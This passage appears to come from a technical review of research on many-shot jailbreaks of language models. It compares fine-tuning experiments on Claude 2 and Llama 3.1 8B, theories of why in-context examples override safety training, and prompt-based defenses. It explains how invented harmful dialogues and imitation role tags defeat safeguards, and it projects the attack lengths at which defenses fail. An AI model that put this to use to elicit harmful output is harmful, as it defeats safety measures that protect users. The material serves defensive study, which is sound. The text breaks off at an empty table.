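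If the pattern does hold for attacks, the smaller model used in the reinforcement learning experiment should have a smaller exponent and so be easier to defend. The full-size model might have done worse with the same training.

### Trained lengths, success rates and other kinds of training

Training prompts contained at most 10 shots, while test prompts contained up to 30. One possible explanation is that the model learned to resist attacks only at the lengths used in training. If so, the obvious remedy would be to train on longer prompts.

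The short length of the training prompts probably does not fully explain the unchanged slope. The graphs of the supervised runs have marks at 4, 8 and 16 shots, so about half of the plotted range lies within the trained lengths. Anil and colleagues say the slope remained similarly high and mention no bend near 10 shots, where the trained lengths end, so the slope probably persisted even at lengths the model had trained on. However, they did not fit the shorter and longer prompts separately or train another model on longer attacks for comparison.

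The training may have worked well in practice at those lengths even if the slope persisted. A falling NLL for one long answer doesn't show how often the model gives any harmful answer, and the paper reports no success rates for the specially trained models.

In their summary on Anthropic's website, Anil and colleagues go further than these measurements. They write that fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak" and that harmful outputs "eventually appeared" as they added dialogues. They may be describing tests they did not publish. The published evidence for supervised training on attack prompts stops at 30 shots. At about that length, even the ordinary Claude 2.0 complied with fewer than one in five harmful requests, so a model with extra training would probably have complied with fewer still. Because the curve was still falling, it is reasonable to extrapolate that the model would eventually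 fail, but the paper does not report observing this directly.

Such a test was feasible, since the team measured success rates at up to 205 shots in the same paper for two defenses that add text to the prompt. Running the specially trained models on those prompts would have shown whether the delay was a few dozen shots or several hundred.

Anil and colleagues draw firmer conclusions about the fine-tuning methods they tried than about fine-tuning in general. They write that their results do not rule out "qualitative changes to existing finetuning pipelines", though they expect such changes to be hard to make without damaging the model in other ways. They did not try training on much longer attacks, penalizing the harmful test answers directly, or including imitation role tags in the training prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery did include imitation tags in 2025, and they credit the tags for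 the flatter slopes they found.

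## Fine-tuning experiments that flattened the slope

In April 2025, Ackerman and Panickssery reported that fine-tuning on attack prompts had flattened the curve in Llama 3.1 8B. The fine-tuning removed the downward slope altogether on three of their four test sets. Panickssery also co-authored the 2024 study by Anil and colleagues, which found no such effect. The later experiment was far smaller, with about 4,000 training examples, and used a model that anyone can download.

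### Training the model to break the pattern

The researchers started from the Instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In each attack example, the user's message contained 8 to 65 invented exchanges in which an assistant misbehaved every time. The real assistant then refused or replied properly.

Training adjusted the weights only to make that final answer more probable, so the model was not trained to produce the invented answers in the context. Each example was used only once. The rest of the data was ordinary conversations and number-sequence tasks, included to preserve the model's normal behavior and its ability to learn from a prompt.

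Half of the attack prompts used imitation role tags. Llama's genuine tags contain special tokens that never occur in natural text, so a company running the model on its own servers can easily sanitize inputs. *Role embeddings*, an earlier interim report by the same researchers, explained that sanitization is not a complete defense because the model learns an attacker's substitute labels from context. The imitation tags in training were meant to prepare the model for this.

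The tests ran from 0 to 48 shots on three sets of harmful questions and one set of insults. The researchers attacked both the original and the fine-tuned model, first with genuine tags and then with imitation tags to simulate a service that sanitizes its input.

### The slopes

In the next table, a negative slope means added shots made the harmful answer more likely, and a positive slope means they made it less likely. The ranges are confidence intervals.

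| Test set | Sanitization only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions 1 | −0.022 ± 0.002 | −0.011 ± 0.002 | −0.013 ± 0.001 |
| Harmful questions 2 | −0.003 ± 0.001 | +0.010 ± 0.001 | +0.003 ± 0.001 |
| Harmful questions 3 | −0.007 ± 0.002 | +0.002 ± 0.001 | +0.001 ± 0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 ± 0.001 | +0.001 ± 0.001 | +0.005 ± 0.001 |

The slope was significantly steeper with no defense than with sanitization on all three sets of harmful questions. On insults it was −0.013 in both cases. Sanitization alone therefore flattened the slope on some material, which differs from the 2024 result, where changing the tags moved only the intercept.

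Fine-tuning went further, making the slope clearly positive on the second set of harmful questions, so longer attacks were less effective. The exception was the first set, where the slope stayed negative after fine-tuning, at −0.011 ± 0.002, and adding sanitization did not help.

Each figure is the change in the logarithm of the per-token NLL when the number of shots doubles. This is the only reading on which the paper's slopes match its starting and final levels. The figures may not equal the exponent α, because that would require the same logarithm base on both axes, but this doesn't affect their signs or their ratios to one another.

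Ackerman and Panickssery call the combination of fine-tuning and sanitization the most effective defense. The slopes alone don't support that ranking. On the second set of harmful questions, adding sanitization to fine-tuning took the slope from +0.010 to +0.003, and on insults from +0.001 to +0.005. The paper marks both as significant improvements, although the slope moved toward zero in one case and away from it in the other. The better argument for the combination is the level of the curve at the longest prompts, where a higher number means a less likely harmful answer:

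| Test set | Sanitization only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions 1 | −0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Harmful questions 2 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Harmful questions 3 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Insults | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

Most of the gain over sanitization came from fine-tuning, and the combination added a little more on three sets.

Fine-tuning changed how the model responds to the examples, and a constant added to every NLL value can't account for the flattening. Such a constant can't turn a falling line into a level or rising one, so it doesn't explain the last three rows of the slope table. It doesn't explain the first row either. Among the attacks with imitation tags, fine-tuning raised the start of the line from 0.05 to 0.10 and made the line about 40% less steep. A constant large enough to raise the start by that much would have flattened the line by less than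 15% if the NLL values are in base-10 logarithms, and by even less in a smaller base.

### What the models wrote

The researchers also had both models answer the attack prompts and used two other language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4, to judge the answers. They instructed the judges to reply yes or no to whether each answer was appropriate, ignoring how thorough or clever it was.

At 48 shots, fine-tuning raised the share of appropriate answers to insults from 4% to 100%. On the first set of harmful questions, the share rose from 56% to 98%, according to one judge. Attacks with zero or four shots mostly failed against both models, and where the models differed significantly, the fine-tuned one did better.

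Anil and colleagues did not report such rates for their specially trained models. The judged answers also make it unlikely that the slopes flattened only because the models' preferred wording changed.

But sanitization alone did about as well by this measure. It stopped every attack on three of the four sets and reached 99% on the first set of harmful questions, even though the slope there was twice as steep as after fine-tuning. The flatter slope therefore made no visible difference on that set at 48 shots, and any benefit would have to appear in longer attacks.

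Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that sanitization looked strong partly because Llama 3.1 8B is a weak model that had trouble interpreting unfamiliar tags. A more capable model would presumably infer who was supposed to be speaking and follow the examples. They expect fine-tuning to have a clearer advantage with such a model.

Fine-tuning also has a practical advantage for models that people can download and run themselves. The developer can't force those users to sanitize inputs, but the weights they download already include the fine-tuning. Users can still undo it with further training, as with any safety fine-tuning on an open model.

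### The projected failure point and the context window

Ackerman and Panickssery project that the fine-tuned model would fail at about 256 shots on the one set where the slope stayed negative. Their danger level is an NLL of 1.0 per token, which has a logarithm of 0. The curve was at 0.03 at 48 shots and fell by 0.011 with each doubling, so it would reach 0 after about 2.7 more doublings, at roughly 320 shots. Starting from the fitted intercept of 0.10 instead gives about 550.

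The threshold is less certain than this arithmetic. The researchers set it by interpolating between the sanitized model's nearly perfect record at 48 shots and the undefended model's 94% record at 4 shots on the same questions. But the sanitized model's curve passed an NLL of 1.0 at about 5 shots and reached −0.06 by 48. If −0.06 were the true danger level, the fine-tuned model would not reach it until about 14,000 shots. Alternatively, the same NLL may mean different things with genuine and imitation tags. Either way, the projection could be off by a factor of 40 or more.

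A longer test would have settled much of this, and was probably possible. Ackerman and Panickssery give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens, but that was the limit of Llama 3, the previous release. Meta lists a window of 128,000 tokens for Llama 3.1, including the 8B model. That window would hold roughly 1,000 shots at the 125 or so tokens per shot that their projection assumes.

So the projected failure point lies well inside the model's real window, which means the window can't be relied on to protect the model. The 48-shot limit also leaves the flat slopes untested over more than four further doublings, and the researchers acknowledge that the curves might begin to fall at untested lengths. They think this is unlikely, because Anil and colleagues saw no change in slope as their attacks grew to hundreds of shots, and suggest that training on longer attacks might fix the problem if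 it appeared.

That argument is weaker than it looks because the 2024 curves with hundreds of shots came from models without this kind of training. A model that has learned to resist attacks of 8 to 65 shots could behave differently at 500, because 500 is outside the range it was trained on.

### Costs to ordinary use

A model could resist many-shot attacks by refusing more often, or by no longer learning from its prompt. The researchers checked for both.

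On OR-Bench, a benchmark that includes harmless requests that sound harmful, the fine-tuned model refused the harmless requests significantly less often than the original model did, and refused the harmful ones at least as often. This is a good result because training a model to refuse usually risks making it refuse more harmless requests.

They tested in-context learning with a parity task that a model could solve only by learning from the examples in its prompt. The two models performed almost identically, which is evidence that the ability was preserved. The 2024 study had no such evidence. However, the training data included number-sequence problems, which may have helped preserve the ability.

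Fine-tuning did little harm to general conversation. On MT-Bench, which uses GPT-4 to score answers in two-turn conversations, the original model scored 7.85 and the fine-tuned one 7.73, a difference that was not significant. The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher on first turns (8.34 against 8.25) and lower on second turns (7.12 against 7.45). The confidence interval for the overall difference runs from a gain of 0.33 to a loss of 0.57, which rules out a large decline but not a modest one.

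Results on longer harmless conversations were more mixed. The judges saw both models' answers side by side and picked the more appropriate one. Two of the test sets, Harmless1 and Harmless2, concerned refusals, and the other two, Nice and Arena, were ordinary chat.

| Test set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred fine-tuned / original | GPT-4 preferred fine-tuned / original |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless1 | 48% / 36% | 52% / 29% |
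| Harmless2 | 67% / 15% | 70% / 11% |
| Nice | 23% / 52% | 20% / 59% |
| Arena | 22% / 53% | 18% / 53% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except Claude's on Harmless1. The judges preferred the fine-tuned model's refusals, apparently because those refusals addressed the particular request, while the original model tended to give a short stock reply. In ordinary chat, the judges preferred the original by more than two to one. Ackerman and Panickssery read through the answers and found that fine-tuning had removed some of the explanatory style and tendency to use lists that the original had gained from reinforcement learning.

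The researchers find it reassuring that the judges saw no significant difference when they rated each answer separately. But the fine-tuned model scored lower in all eight comparisons, usually by one percentage point and by as much as nine (69% against 78% on Arena, as judged by GPT-4). The eight results are not independent, since both judges rated the same answers, and each set seems to have contained only about 100. Even so, a small real loss is more likely than none. The researchers suspect that more varied conversations in the training data would fix this loss, and they recommend further testing before any company uses the method in a leading model.

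### A stronger variant they abandoned

The researchers also tried training the model on the fake assistant's answers inside the attack prompts, as well as on the real assistant's final answer. They reasoned that a model that had to predict bad behavior from the fake assistant and good behavior from the real one would learn to tell them apart more sharply.

They found the variant "remarkably effective at flattening the NLL slopes". The judged answers and the tests of other abilities also looked good. They still dropped it because it trained the model directly on harmful text, and they could not rule out that the model was learning to behave harmfully.

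This was a sensible decision, and there is another reason to be cautious about the flat slopes. The 2024 supervised run flattened the slope on harmless answers by leaving the model nothing to learn from the examples. Training on harmful answers could flatten their slope in the same way. The model would then have learned the harmful material better, yet appear more resistant to it when judged by the slope alone.

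### Why the two studies disagree

The closest comparison is the supervised experiment that Anil and colleagues ran on attack prompts. Both experiments paired attacks with good answers, but they differed in almost everything else.

| | Anil and colleagues | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 2 generation | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Training data | About 1 billion tokens | About 4,000 examples |
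| Shots in training | 1–10 | 8–65 |
| Shots in tests | 1–30 | 0–48 |
| Imitation tags in training | None reported | Half of attack prompts |
| NLL measured over | Whole answer | Average token |

The amount of training can't explain why the earlier attempt failed. Even if each of the 4,000 examples had filled 8,192 tokens, they would total about 33 million tokens, a quarter of what the 2024 model had processed by its first checkpoint after training began.

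Ackerman and Panickssery credit the imitation tags for the flatter slope. Without them, they write, the fine-tuned model "does not generalize beyond its training set". This plausibly explains why a model trained only on genuine tags would fail against imitations. It is a less convincing explanation of the 2024 curves, because those tests used the same kinds of prompt as the training data, and the slope persisted even at lengths the model had trained on.

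The tags could still matter indirectly. A model that sees only one format may learn a narrow response to that format, while varied tags may teach it a broader lesson, such as treating a long run of bad answers as a sign of an attack. That would fit the positive slope on the second set of harmful questions, since a longer run is a clearer sign. It would also explain why the fine-tuned model resisted attacks with genuine tags, where the formatting doesn't distinguish the fake assistant from the real one. This is a guess that neither study tested.

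The researchers' earlier work suggests that imitation tags are not enough by themselves. *Role embeddings* was mainly about a method of marking who wrote each token, but it included ordinary fine-tuning as a control. The control used about 2,000 examples, and all of its attack prompts had varied imitation tags. This fine-tuning flattened the curve less than the marking method did, and on insults it sometimes made the model more vulnerable, as measured by NLL.

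The report attributes the result on insults to writing style. Claude had written the test insults and much of the training data. Fine-tuning made the model sound more like Claude, which probably made the insults more likely too. If that is right, the control may have improved the model's behavior while its NLL got worse, and the experiment is weaker evidence against the tags than it first appears. It is also an example of the wording problem that makes NLL hard to interpret. Between the two projects, the researchers doubled the training set and improved its composition, and either change could have contributed to the better result.

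Training length is at least as plausible an explanation as the tags. The 2025 training prompts covered every length from 8 shots to well beyond the longest test, while the 2024 prompts stopped at a third of the longest test length. That mismatch is probably not the full explanation, but short attacks may also make poor training examples. If a model already resists most ten-shot prompts, training on them may do little to help it resist the strong pressure of fifty examples.

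Model size could also matter. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from harmful examples, so a model with 8 billion parameters may have been easier to fix. Llama's reported difficulty with unfamiliar tags is also relevant here. A defense that appears to remove the slope in a small model may leave one in a model that learns better from the attack's examples.

The choice between per-token and whole-answer NLL probably explains little. The two slopes can differ somewhat if the answers vary in length, because long answers dominate the whole-answer total. That difference is unlikely to turn a persistent slope into a positive one, and the choice of measure couldn't have improved the judged answers.

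The later tests reached 48 shots instead of 30, so they were longer by the measure that matters most for a curve plotted against shots. They may still have been shorter in tokens. At about 125 tokens per shot, 48 shots come to 6,000 tokens, while 30 shots would come to about 10,000 at the roughly 340 tokens per shot of the longest attacks on Claude 2.0. If resistance weakens with prompt length as well as with the number of examples, the Llama tests were the easier ones.

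Experiments on Llama 3.1 8B alone could separate most of these explanations. Researchers would train four versions, one for each combination of imitation tags (present or absent) and maximum attack length (10 or 65 shots). They would keep the total number of training tokens equal and test every version with both genuine and imitation tags. The slope with genuine tags should flatten in both versions trained on imitation tags if those tags are responsible, and in both versions trained on long attacks if length is responsible. Reporting both kinds of NLL from the same runs would settle the measurement question without additional runs.

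The tests should run to at least 512 shots, past the projected failure point, with answers judged at each length. Compute is not a serious obstacle, since a training run for *Role embeddings*, on half as many examples, took about 15 minutes on a single data-center GPU, although longer prompts would take more time. Repeating the four versions on a larger model from the same family would then show whether the slope stays flat at a larger size.

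## Theories of why training moves the start of the curve and not its slope

In the Claude 2 experiments, fine-tuning raised the intercept but did not change the exponent. In Llama 3.1 8B, it flattened the slope. Four theories of how examples in a prompt change a model's behavior bear on this conflict. They differ on what determines the slope, and therefore on what kind of training could change it.

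### Examples as evidence about the task

Arora and colleagues treat in-context learning as an application of Bayes' theorem. The model starts with a probability for each task it might be performing, such as answering as a safe assistant or as one that complies with anything. Each example in the prompt is more likely under some tasks than others, and the probabilities shift to match. With two tasks, the probability of a harmful answer after n harmful shots is

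P(n) = (ρ₁·p₁^(kn+1) + ρ₀·p₀^(kn+1)) / (ρ₁·p₁^(kn) + ρ₀·p₀^(kn))

The priors ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the starting probabilities of the harmful and the safe task. The per-example probabilities p₁ and p₀ measure how likely each task makes an answer like those in the prompt. The learning efficiency k allows for the fact that a long, informative example can teach more than a short one. (Arora and colleagues write it as K, the letter used here for the offset.)

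The odds on the harmful task are then

odds(n) = (ρ₁/ρ₀)·(p₁/p₀)^(kn)

Every shot multiplies the odds by the same factor, a rule that Zhang and colleagues also use for the log-odds of a harmful mode. Training that changes only the priors changes where the odds start but not how fast they grow.

Suppose the odds of compliance start at a million to one against, and each shot doubles them. The model becomes as likely to comply as to refuse after about 20 shots, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Training that makes compliance a thousand times less likely at the start raises the number of shots needed by only about 10.

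| Starting odds against compliance | Shots to even odds if each doubles the odds | Shots to even odds if each raises the odds by 41% |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand to one | 10 | 20 |
| A million to one | 20 | 40 |
| A billion to one | 30 | 60 |

The law also has a counterpart to the offset. With many shots, P(n) approaches p₁, so the NLL levels out at −log p₁.

This account explains why examples keep working after safety training, but it doesn't quite reproduce the Claude 2 curves. In the doubling example, each shot lowers the NLL by 0.69 while harmful answers are rare. A lower prior adds a constant to the NLL, which flattens the line on logarithmic axes. Between 1 and 10 shots, the apparent exponent is 0.28 if the odds against a harmful answer start at a million to one, and 0.16 if they start at a billion to one. So a change in the prior alone should have appeared as a smaller exponent.

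Anil and colleagues saw no such flattening, but they could have missed it because their test answers were long. A thousandfold drop in the prior adds about 7 to the negative log-likelihood (NLL). For a long answer with an NLL of 300, that flattens the line by only about 2%.

### Fine-tuning small models on artificial data

To find out which terms training changes, Arora and colleagues built small models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained the models on equal shares of text from five hidden Markov models, which are random processes that generate sequences by moving between hidden states. Because they knew the true shares, they could check the fitted priors against them. The priors were noisy but roughly equal, and longer examples gave a higher learning efficiency, as expected. Models with only one or two layers didn't learn from examples on this task.

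They then fine-tuned the models on text from one favored source. The amount of text ranged from 1% to 100% of the amount in five passes through the original training data. Past a certain amount, the prior jumped toward the favored source, and larger models needed more fine-tuning before this happened. Small amounts of fine-tuning changed the priors strongly but left the models' knowledge of the other sources mostly intact, so examples could still bring the suppressed behavior back. Larger amounts also reduced the per-example probabilities for those sources.

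Enough fine-tuning can therefore change more than the prior. Arora and colleagues suggest that real instruction tuning may use too little computing power, compared with the original training, to do this.

A similar experiment used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one output over another in each pair. This training changed the model's knowledge more broadly and even lowered the per-example probabilities for the favored source.

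The fitted terms become less reliable as training goes on. The law's average error was 3% of the mean probability before fine-tuning, 7% after supervised fine-tuning (above 10% after the heaviest runs) and 9% after preference optimization. The other three formulas fit about as badly, so the curves had changed in a way that none of the four described well.

### What instruction tuning changed in Llama 3.1 8B

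Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta's instruction tuning. The tuned model had lower priors on harmful requests and on three undesirable personality traits, but with enough examples the fitted probability of the harmful task still approached certainty. They conclude that instruction tuning "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge".

Their other fitted values don't support such a clean division:

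| Test set | Efficiency k, before | Efficiency k, after | Per-example probability, before | Per-example probability, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |

The personality rows give ranges because the researchers fitted answers that show the trait and answers that don't.

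On harmful requests, efficiency more than doubled, while on the personality sets it fell by more than half. Efficiency alone doesn't show whether each shot became more persuasive, since that also depends on the ratio p₁/p₀. The drop in per-example probability on harmful requests raises the offset, the level at which the NLL flattens out, from 0.17 to 0.94.

That increase may not reflect safety. On harmful requests, the researchers measured the probability of a fixed compliant opening phrase instead of a whole answer, and instruction tuning may have taught the model only to open its answers differently. The fit was also much worse on these requests, with an error for the tuned model of 19% of the mean probability, compared with 1% to 2% on the personality sets. For Gemma 2B, a small Google model, the error on harmful requests was larger than the mean.

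### Evidence with diminishing returns

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, keep the Bayesian framework but let evidence build up more slowly as the prompt grows:

log-odds = b + a·m + γ·n^(1−d)

The starting log-odds are b, γ sets the strength of the evidence, and d, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly further examples lose their force. The term a·m is the effect of activation steering, a technique that adds a vector of size m to the model's internal activity to push it toward or away from a behavior. The odds become even at

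n = (−(b + a·m)/γ)^(1/(1−d))

Lowering the starting odds adds more shots to the attack here than in the doubling example. With d = 0.5, the number of shots needed grows as the square of the starting log-odds. An attack that needs 20 shots when the odds are a million to one against needs 45 when they are a billion to one against, compared with 30 in the doubling example.

The researchers tested the formula on the Instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned. They used five sets of yes-or-no personality questions, up to 128 shots and a range of steering strengths. For strengths left out of the fitting, predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. The predicted and measured numbers of shots at which the target behavior took over had a correlation of 0.97.

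When steered toward a trait, the model needed fewer examples to adopt it, and steering away had the opposite effect. A single formula with fixed γ and d fit all these curves well. This is good evidence that a model's starting inclination can change without changing how it responds to examples.

But the experiment varied steering rather than training, and fine-tuning changes weights throughout a model, so it could affect γ as well as b. The results also cover only a limited range of steering strengths, and steering had no clear effect on some models, including phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues report that their formula fits averages better than individual responses, so it may not describe any single request accurately.

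### A proof that some prompt will work

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove that, under certain assumptions, a model with any chance of behaving badly has a prompt that will bring the behavior out. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = π·P_bad + (1 − π)·P_good

The weight π is the share of the bad component before any prompt. They score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and make these assumptions:

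- The weight π is greater than zero.
- The bad component's average score is at or below some negative number g after every possible prompt.
- The two components stay distinguishable. On average, each further sentence from the bad component adds more than β to log(P_bad/P_good), however long the text already is.

Then for any small ε, there is a prompt of

(1/β)·(log(1/π) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences that brings the model's average score below g + ε.

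The proof follows from how a prompt s changes the weight of the bad component, which becomes

1 / (1 + ((1 − π)/π)·P_good(s)/P_bad(s))

Some prompt s shrinks the ratio P_good(s)/P_bad(s) by a factor of at least e^β per sentence. As the prompt gets longer, the weight on the model's bad component approaches 1, and the model behaves like that component. If safety training divides the bad component's initial weight, π, by a thousand, the prompt length that guarantees bad behavior grows by only 6.9/β sentences.

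For Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/π) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20, on behaviors such as disagreeableness and anti-immigration views. With ε = 0.1, even the values most favorable to the defender give a prompt length of about seven sentences. That is far shorter than the attacks on Claude 2.0, so the estimates probably don't carry over to dangerous requests. The estimates are also indirect, because nobody can extract the bad component from a real model. The researchers used a copy fine-tuned to behave badly in its place.

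They also found that β was about five times larger in a safety-trained Llama 2 model than in the version without safety training. They conjecture that reinforcement learning makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behavior. If so, each example would count for more after training. Each example would have to count for more for the exponent to stay the same while the intercept rises, so the conjecture fits the Claude 2 results better than a change in the prior alone.

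The easiest assumption to doubt is that one component behaves badly after every possible prompt. Any distribution can be split mathematically into two components, but this doesn't guarantee that one of them behaves that way. Later sentences could also add less and less evidence to distinguish the components, in which case the total may never overcome a small π. Wolf and colleagues note that they can relax the distinguishability assumption to allow a power-law decline, but the required prompt length may then no longer grow with the logarithm of 1/π.

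Even where the assumptions hold, the prompt that the theorem guarantees may not fit in the context window, and it need not be a many-shot attack. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, not a long harmful answer.

An extension of the theorem helps explain why invented dialogues are useful to an attacker. They contain no refusals, whereas in a real conversation the model's refusals are evidence for the good component, and the attacker has to supply more text to overcome them.

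### One attention head

Anil and colleagues offer an explanation that involves no beliefs or tasks. A language model combines information from earlier tokens through attention heads. Each head gives the earlier positions weights that add up to 1, and outputs a weighted average of the vectors it reads from them. The researchers imagine that a single head carries everything the model learns from the shots to the final question. It gives every shot the same weight and the rest to a marker at the start of the text:

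output(n) = [c/(n + c)]·v₀ + [n/(n + c)]·v̄

Here v₀ is the contribution of the start marker, v̄ is the average contribution of the shots, and c measures how much attention the marker gets relative to one shot.

If the shots are exact repetitions, v̄ is the same vector v at every length. The output differs from its final value by [c/(n + c)]·(v₀ − v), which shrinks like 1/n when n is large, so the exponent is 1.

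If the shots vary, each one contributes the shared lesson plus something specific to that example. The specific parts average out, but by the central limit theorem their average shrinks only like 1/√n. This is slower than the 1/n rate for identical shots, so it determines the exponent, which is 1/2. Halving the remaining distance therefore takes about four times as many shots if they vary, compared with twice as many if they are identical.

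The final step assumes that the rest of the model responds smoothly, so that a small change in the head's output produces a proportional change in the probability of a harmful answer. As long as that probability doesn't approach zero in the limit, the NLL follows a power law with the same exponent.

This theory gives the simplest explanation of the four for why the exponent doesn't change. The exponent comes from the arithmetic of averaging and the variety of the examples, and fine-tuning affects neither. Fine-tuning can change the vectors, the attention weights and the response of later layers, but these affect only C and K. With exact repetitions, c/(n + c) equals (1 + n/c)^(−1), which is the bounded power law with n_c = c and an exponent of 1. Training the head to pay less attention to the shots would therefore make the curve start falling later without changing how steep it eventually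 becomes.

Anil and colleagues left tests of this mechanism to future work, and one of their own results counts against it. The exponent grew with model size in the Claude 2.0 family, but the derivation allows only exponents of 1 or 1/2, whatever the model's size. More than one attention head may be involved, or larger models may extract the shared lesson differently.

Arora and colleagues object that formulas which level off at both ends fit real models better than the plain power law this derivation produces. This objection seems weaker, because the differences in fit were mostly not significant, and the exact expression c/(n + c) does level off at zero shots, although its approximation for large n does not.

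### Internal drift and implicit fine-tuning

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, studied how the shots affect the internal activity of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They recorded this activity at the last token of a harmful query after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful examples, then plotted it in a two-dimensional projection fitted beforehand to separate harmful and benign prompts.

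After one example, the query's representation lay among those of harmful prompts, and the model refused. The representation moved closer to the benign side with each longer prompt tested, and was on that side after 16 examples.

This measurement is useful because it shows that the shots change how the model represents the same query. It doesn't establish that the drift causes compliance, and part of the drift could come from the prompt's length or format. Harmless dialogues of the same length would help control for this. Chen and colleagues describe the drift as near-linear, but a straight path in the projection doesn't show that each shot moves the representation the same distance.

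They explain the drift as temporary fine-tuning. Earlier research had shown that attention can act like a series of small updates to a model's weights. Chen and colleagues argue that n harmful examples act like gradient steps, the adjustments that training makes to raise the probability of the desired answers. To a first approximation, the representation Z of the query x moves by

ΔZ ≈ −(η/n)·Σᵢ ∇Z(x)·∇Lᵢ

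where η is the size of the step, Lᵢ measures how poorly the model predicts the i-th harmful answer, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights.

The paper presents this expansion as a proof of the equivalence, but the derivation assumes much of what it is meant to show. It defines the effect of the context as the effect of a gradient step, then works out what such a step would do. The approximation also requires a small η, but the measured drift is large enough to move the query from one region to another.

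The formula also averages over the examples. If 16 examples have similar gradients, their average is about the same as the gradient of one, so the formula by itself doesn't explain why the drift grows with n. Adding the steps together would explain it, and so would a step size that increases with n, but the derivation doesn't favor either one, and it doesn't give an exponent.

The idea suggests why ordinary safety training might not change the slope. Safety training changes the weights from which the temporary updates start. It doesn't make the updates smaller, since a model that assigns the harmful answers low probability has more to learn from them. Chen and colleagues build a prompt-based defense on this theory, but a successful defense would not by itself confirm the derivation.

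### How training could flatten the slope

Under all four theories, the slope could flatten if the model stopped treating the examples as evidence about its own behavior. In Bayesian terms, the model needs another explanation for a prompt full of harmful dialogues, namely that a user has pasted in a staged conversation and the real assistant should still refuse.

Suppose the harmful task has a prior of one in a million and the "staged dialogue" task has a prior of one in a thousand. Both tasks make the harmful examples twice as likely as ordinary safe behavior does.

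| Shots | Chance of harm without the staged-dialogue task | Chance of harm with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 20 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The examples still rule out an ordinary conversation, but they don't show whether the text comes from a harmful assistant or a staged dialogue. The curve falls at first and then levels out at an NLL of 6.9, so the defense has raised the offset. If long runs of bad answers were more typical of staged dialogues than of a harmful assistant, the curve would turn upward, as it did on one of Ackerman and Panickssery's test sets.

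The example supports training length as an explanation for the conflicting results, although its numbers are invented. At 10 shots, the longest attack in the Claude 2 training data, the two columns differ by only a factor of two, and harm is rare in both.

The theories fit the two sets of experiments to different degrees:

| Theory | Unchanged exponent in Claude 2 models | Flat slope in Llama 3.1 8B |
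|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating | Approximate fit; a lower prior alone should flatten the line slightly | Possible if the examples are equally likely under safe and harmful behavior |
| Wolf and colleagues' theorem | Fits if training also raised β | Possible for many-shot prompts, but some other prompt would still work |
| One attention head | Good fit, but doesn't explain the effect of model size | Possible if the examples no longer push toward harm, so that C is zero |
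| Implicit fine-tuning | No prediction for the exponent | Possible if updates from the examples no longer affect the final answer |

The Bayesian theory also explains why examples of harmless answers lost their effect in the Claude 2 supervised run. If the prior on the harmless task was already close to 1, more examples could hardly raise the task's probability.

None of the theories predicted which fine-tuning method would flatten the slope. The Bayesian theory is the easiest to test, because its terms can be estimated from a model's answers. Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuned Llama is a good model to test, since estimates for the original model already exist. If fine-tuning taught it to recognize staged dialogues, the Bayesian law with only two tasks should fit its answers poorly, or fit them only with a much weaker response to each shot.

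Such a result would not show how the model responds to other attacks. Under Wolf and colleagues' assumptions, a model that has learned to ignore invented dialogues can still have a bad component, which a different kind of prompt could bring out.

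## Success-rate tests of defenses that rewrite the prompt

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but a developer can instead add text to each prompt before the model reads it, such as a warning or an example of a refusal. In published tests, some of these additions cut the success rate of many-shot attacks from above 60% to below 5%, while others hardly helped. Researchers measured only the success rate, so the additions' effect on the intercept and the exponent is unknown.

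### Example refusals before the attack

In-Context Defense places example refusals ahead of the user's prompt, so that in-context learning works in the defender's favor. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, introduced it and argued that one or two refusals could be enough. Like Wolf and colleagues, they treat a model as a mixture of a harmful and a safe source of text. Suppose that λ is the harmful source's share, and that each refusal is more likely under the safe source by a factor of at least e^Δ. Then

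k ≥ (1/Δ)·(ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε))

refusals bring the expected harmfulness of the model's answer to within ε of the safe source's. In a safety-trained model λ is close to zero, so the term containing it almost vanishes. In the matching formula for an attacker's harmful examples, that term is ln(1/λ), which is large.

This result applies to prompts that contain refusals and no harmful examples. If a prompt contains s refusals and h harmful examples, all equally informative, the same assumptions give

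log-odds of the harmful source = ln(λ/(1 − λ)) + Δ·(h − s)

Each refusal then cancels one harmful example, wherever it appears in the prompt. If an attacker can add hundreds of harmful examples, those examples will easily outnumber a handful of refusals.

Wei and colleagues saw the problem in their own tests on Vicuna 7B, a small open model:

| Harmful examples in the attack | No defense | One refusal | Two refusals |
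|---|---|---|---|
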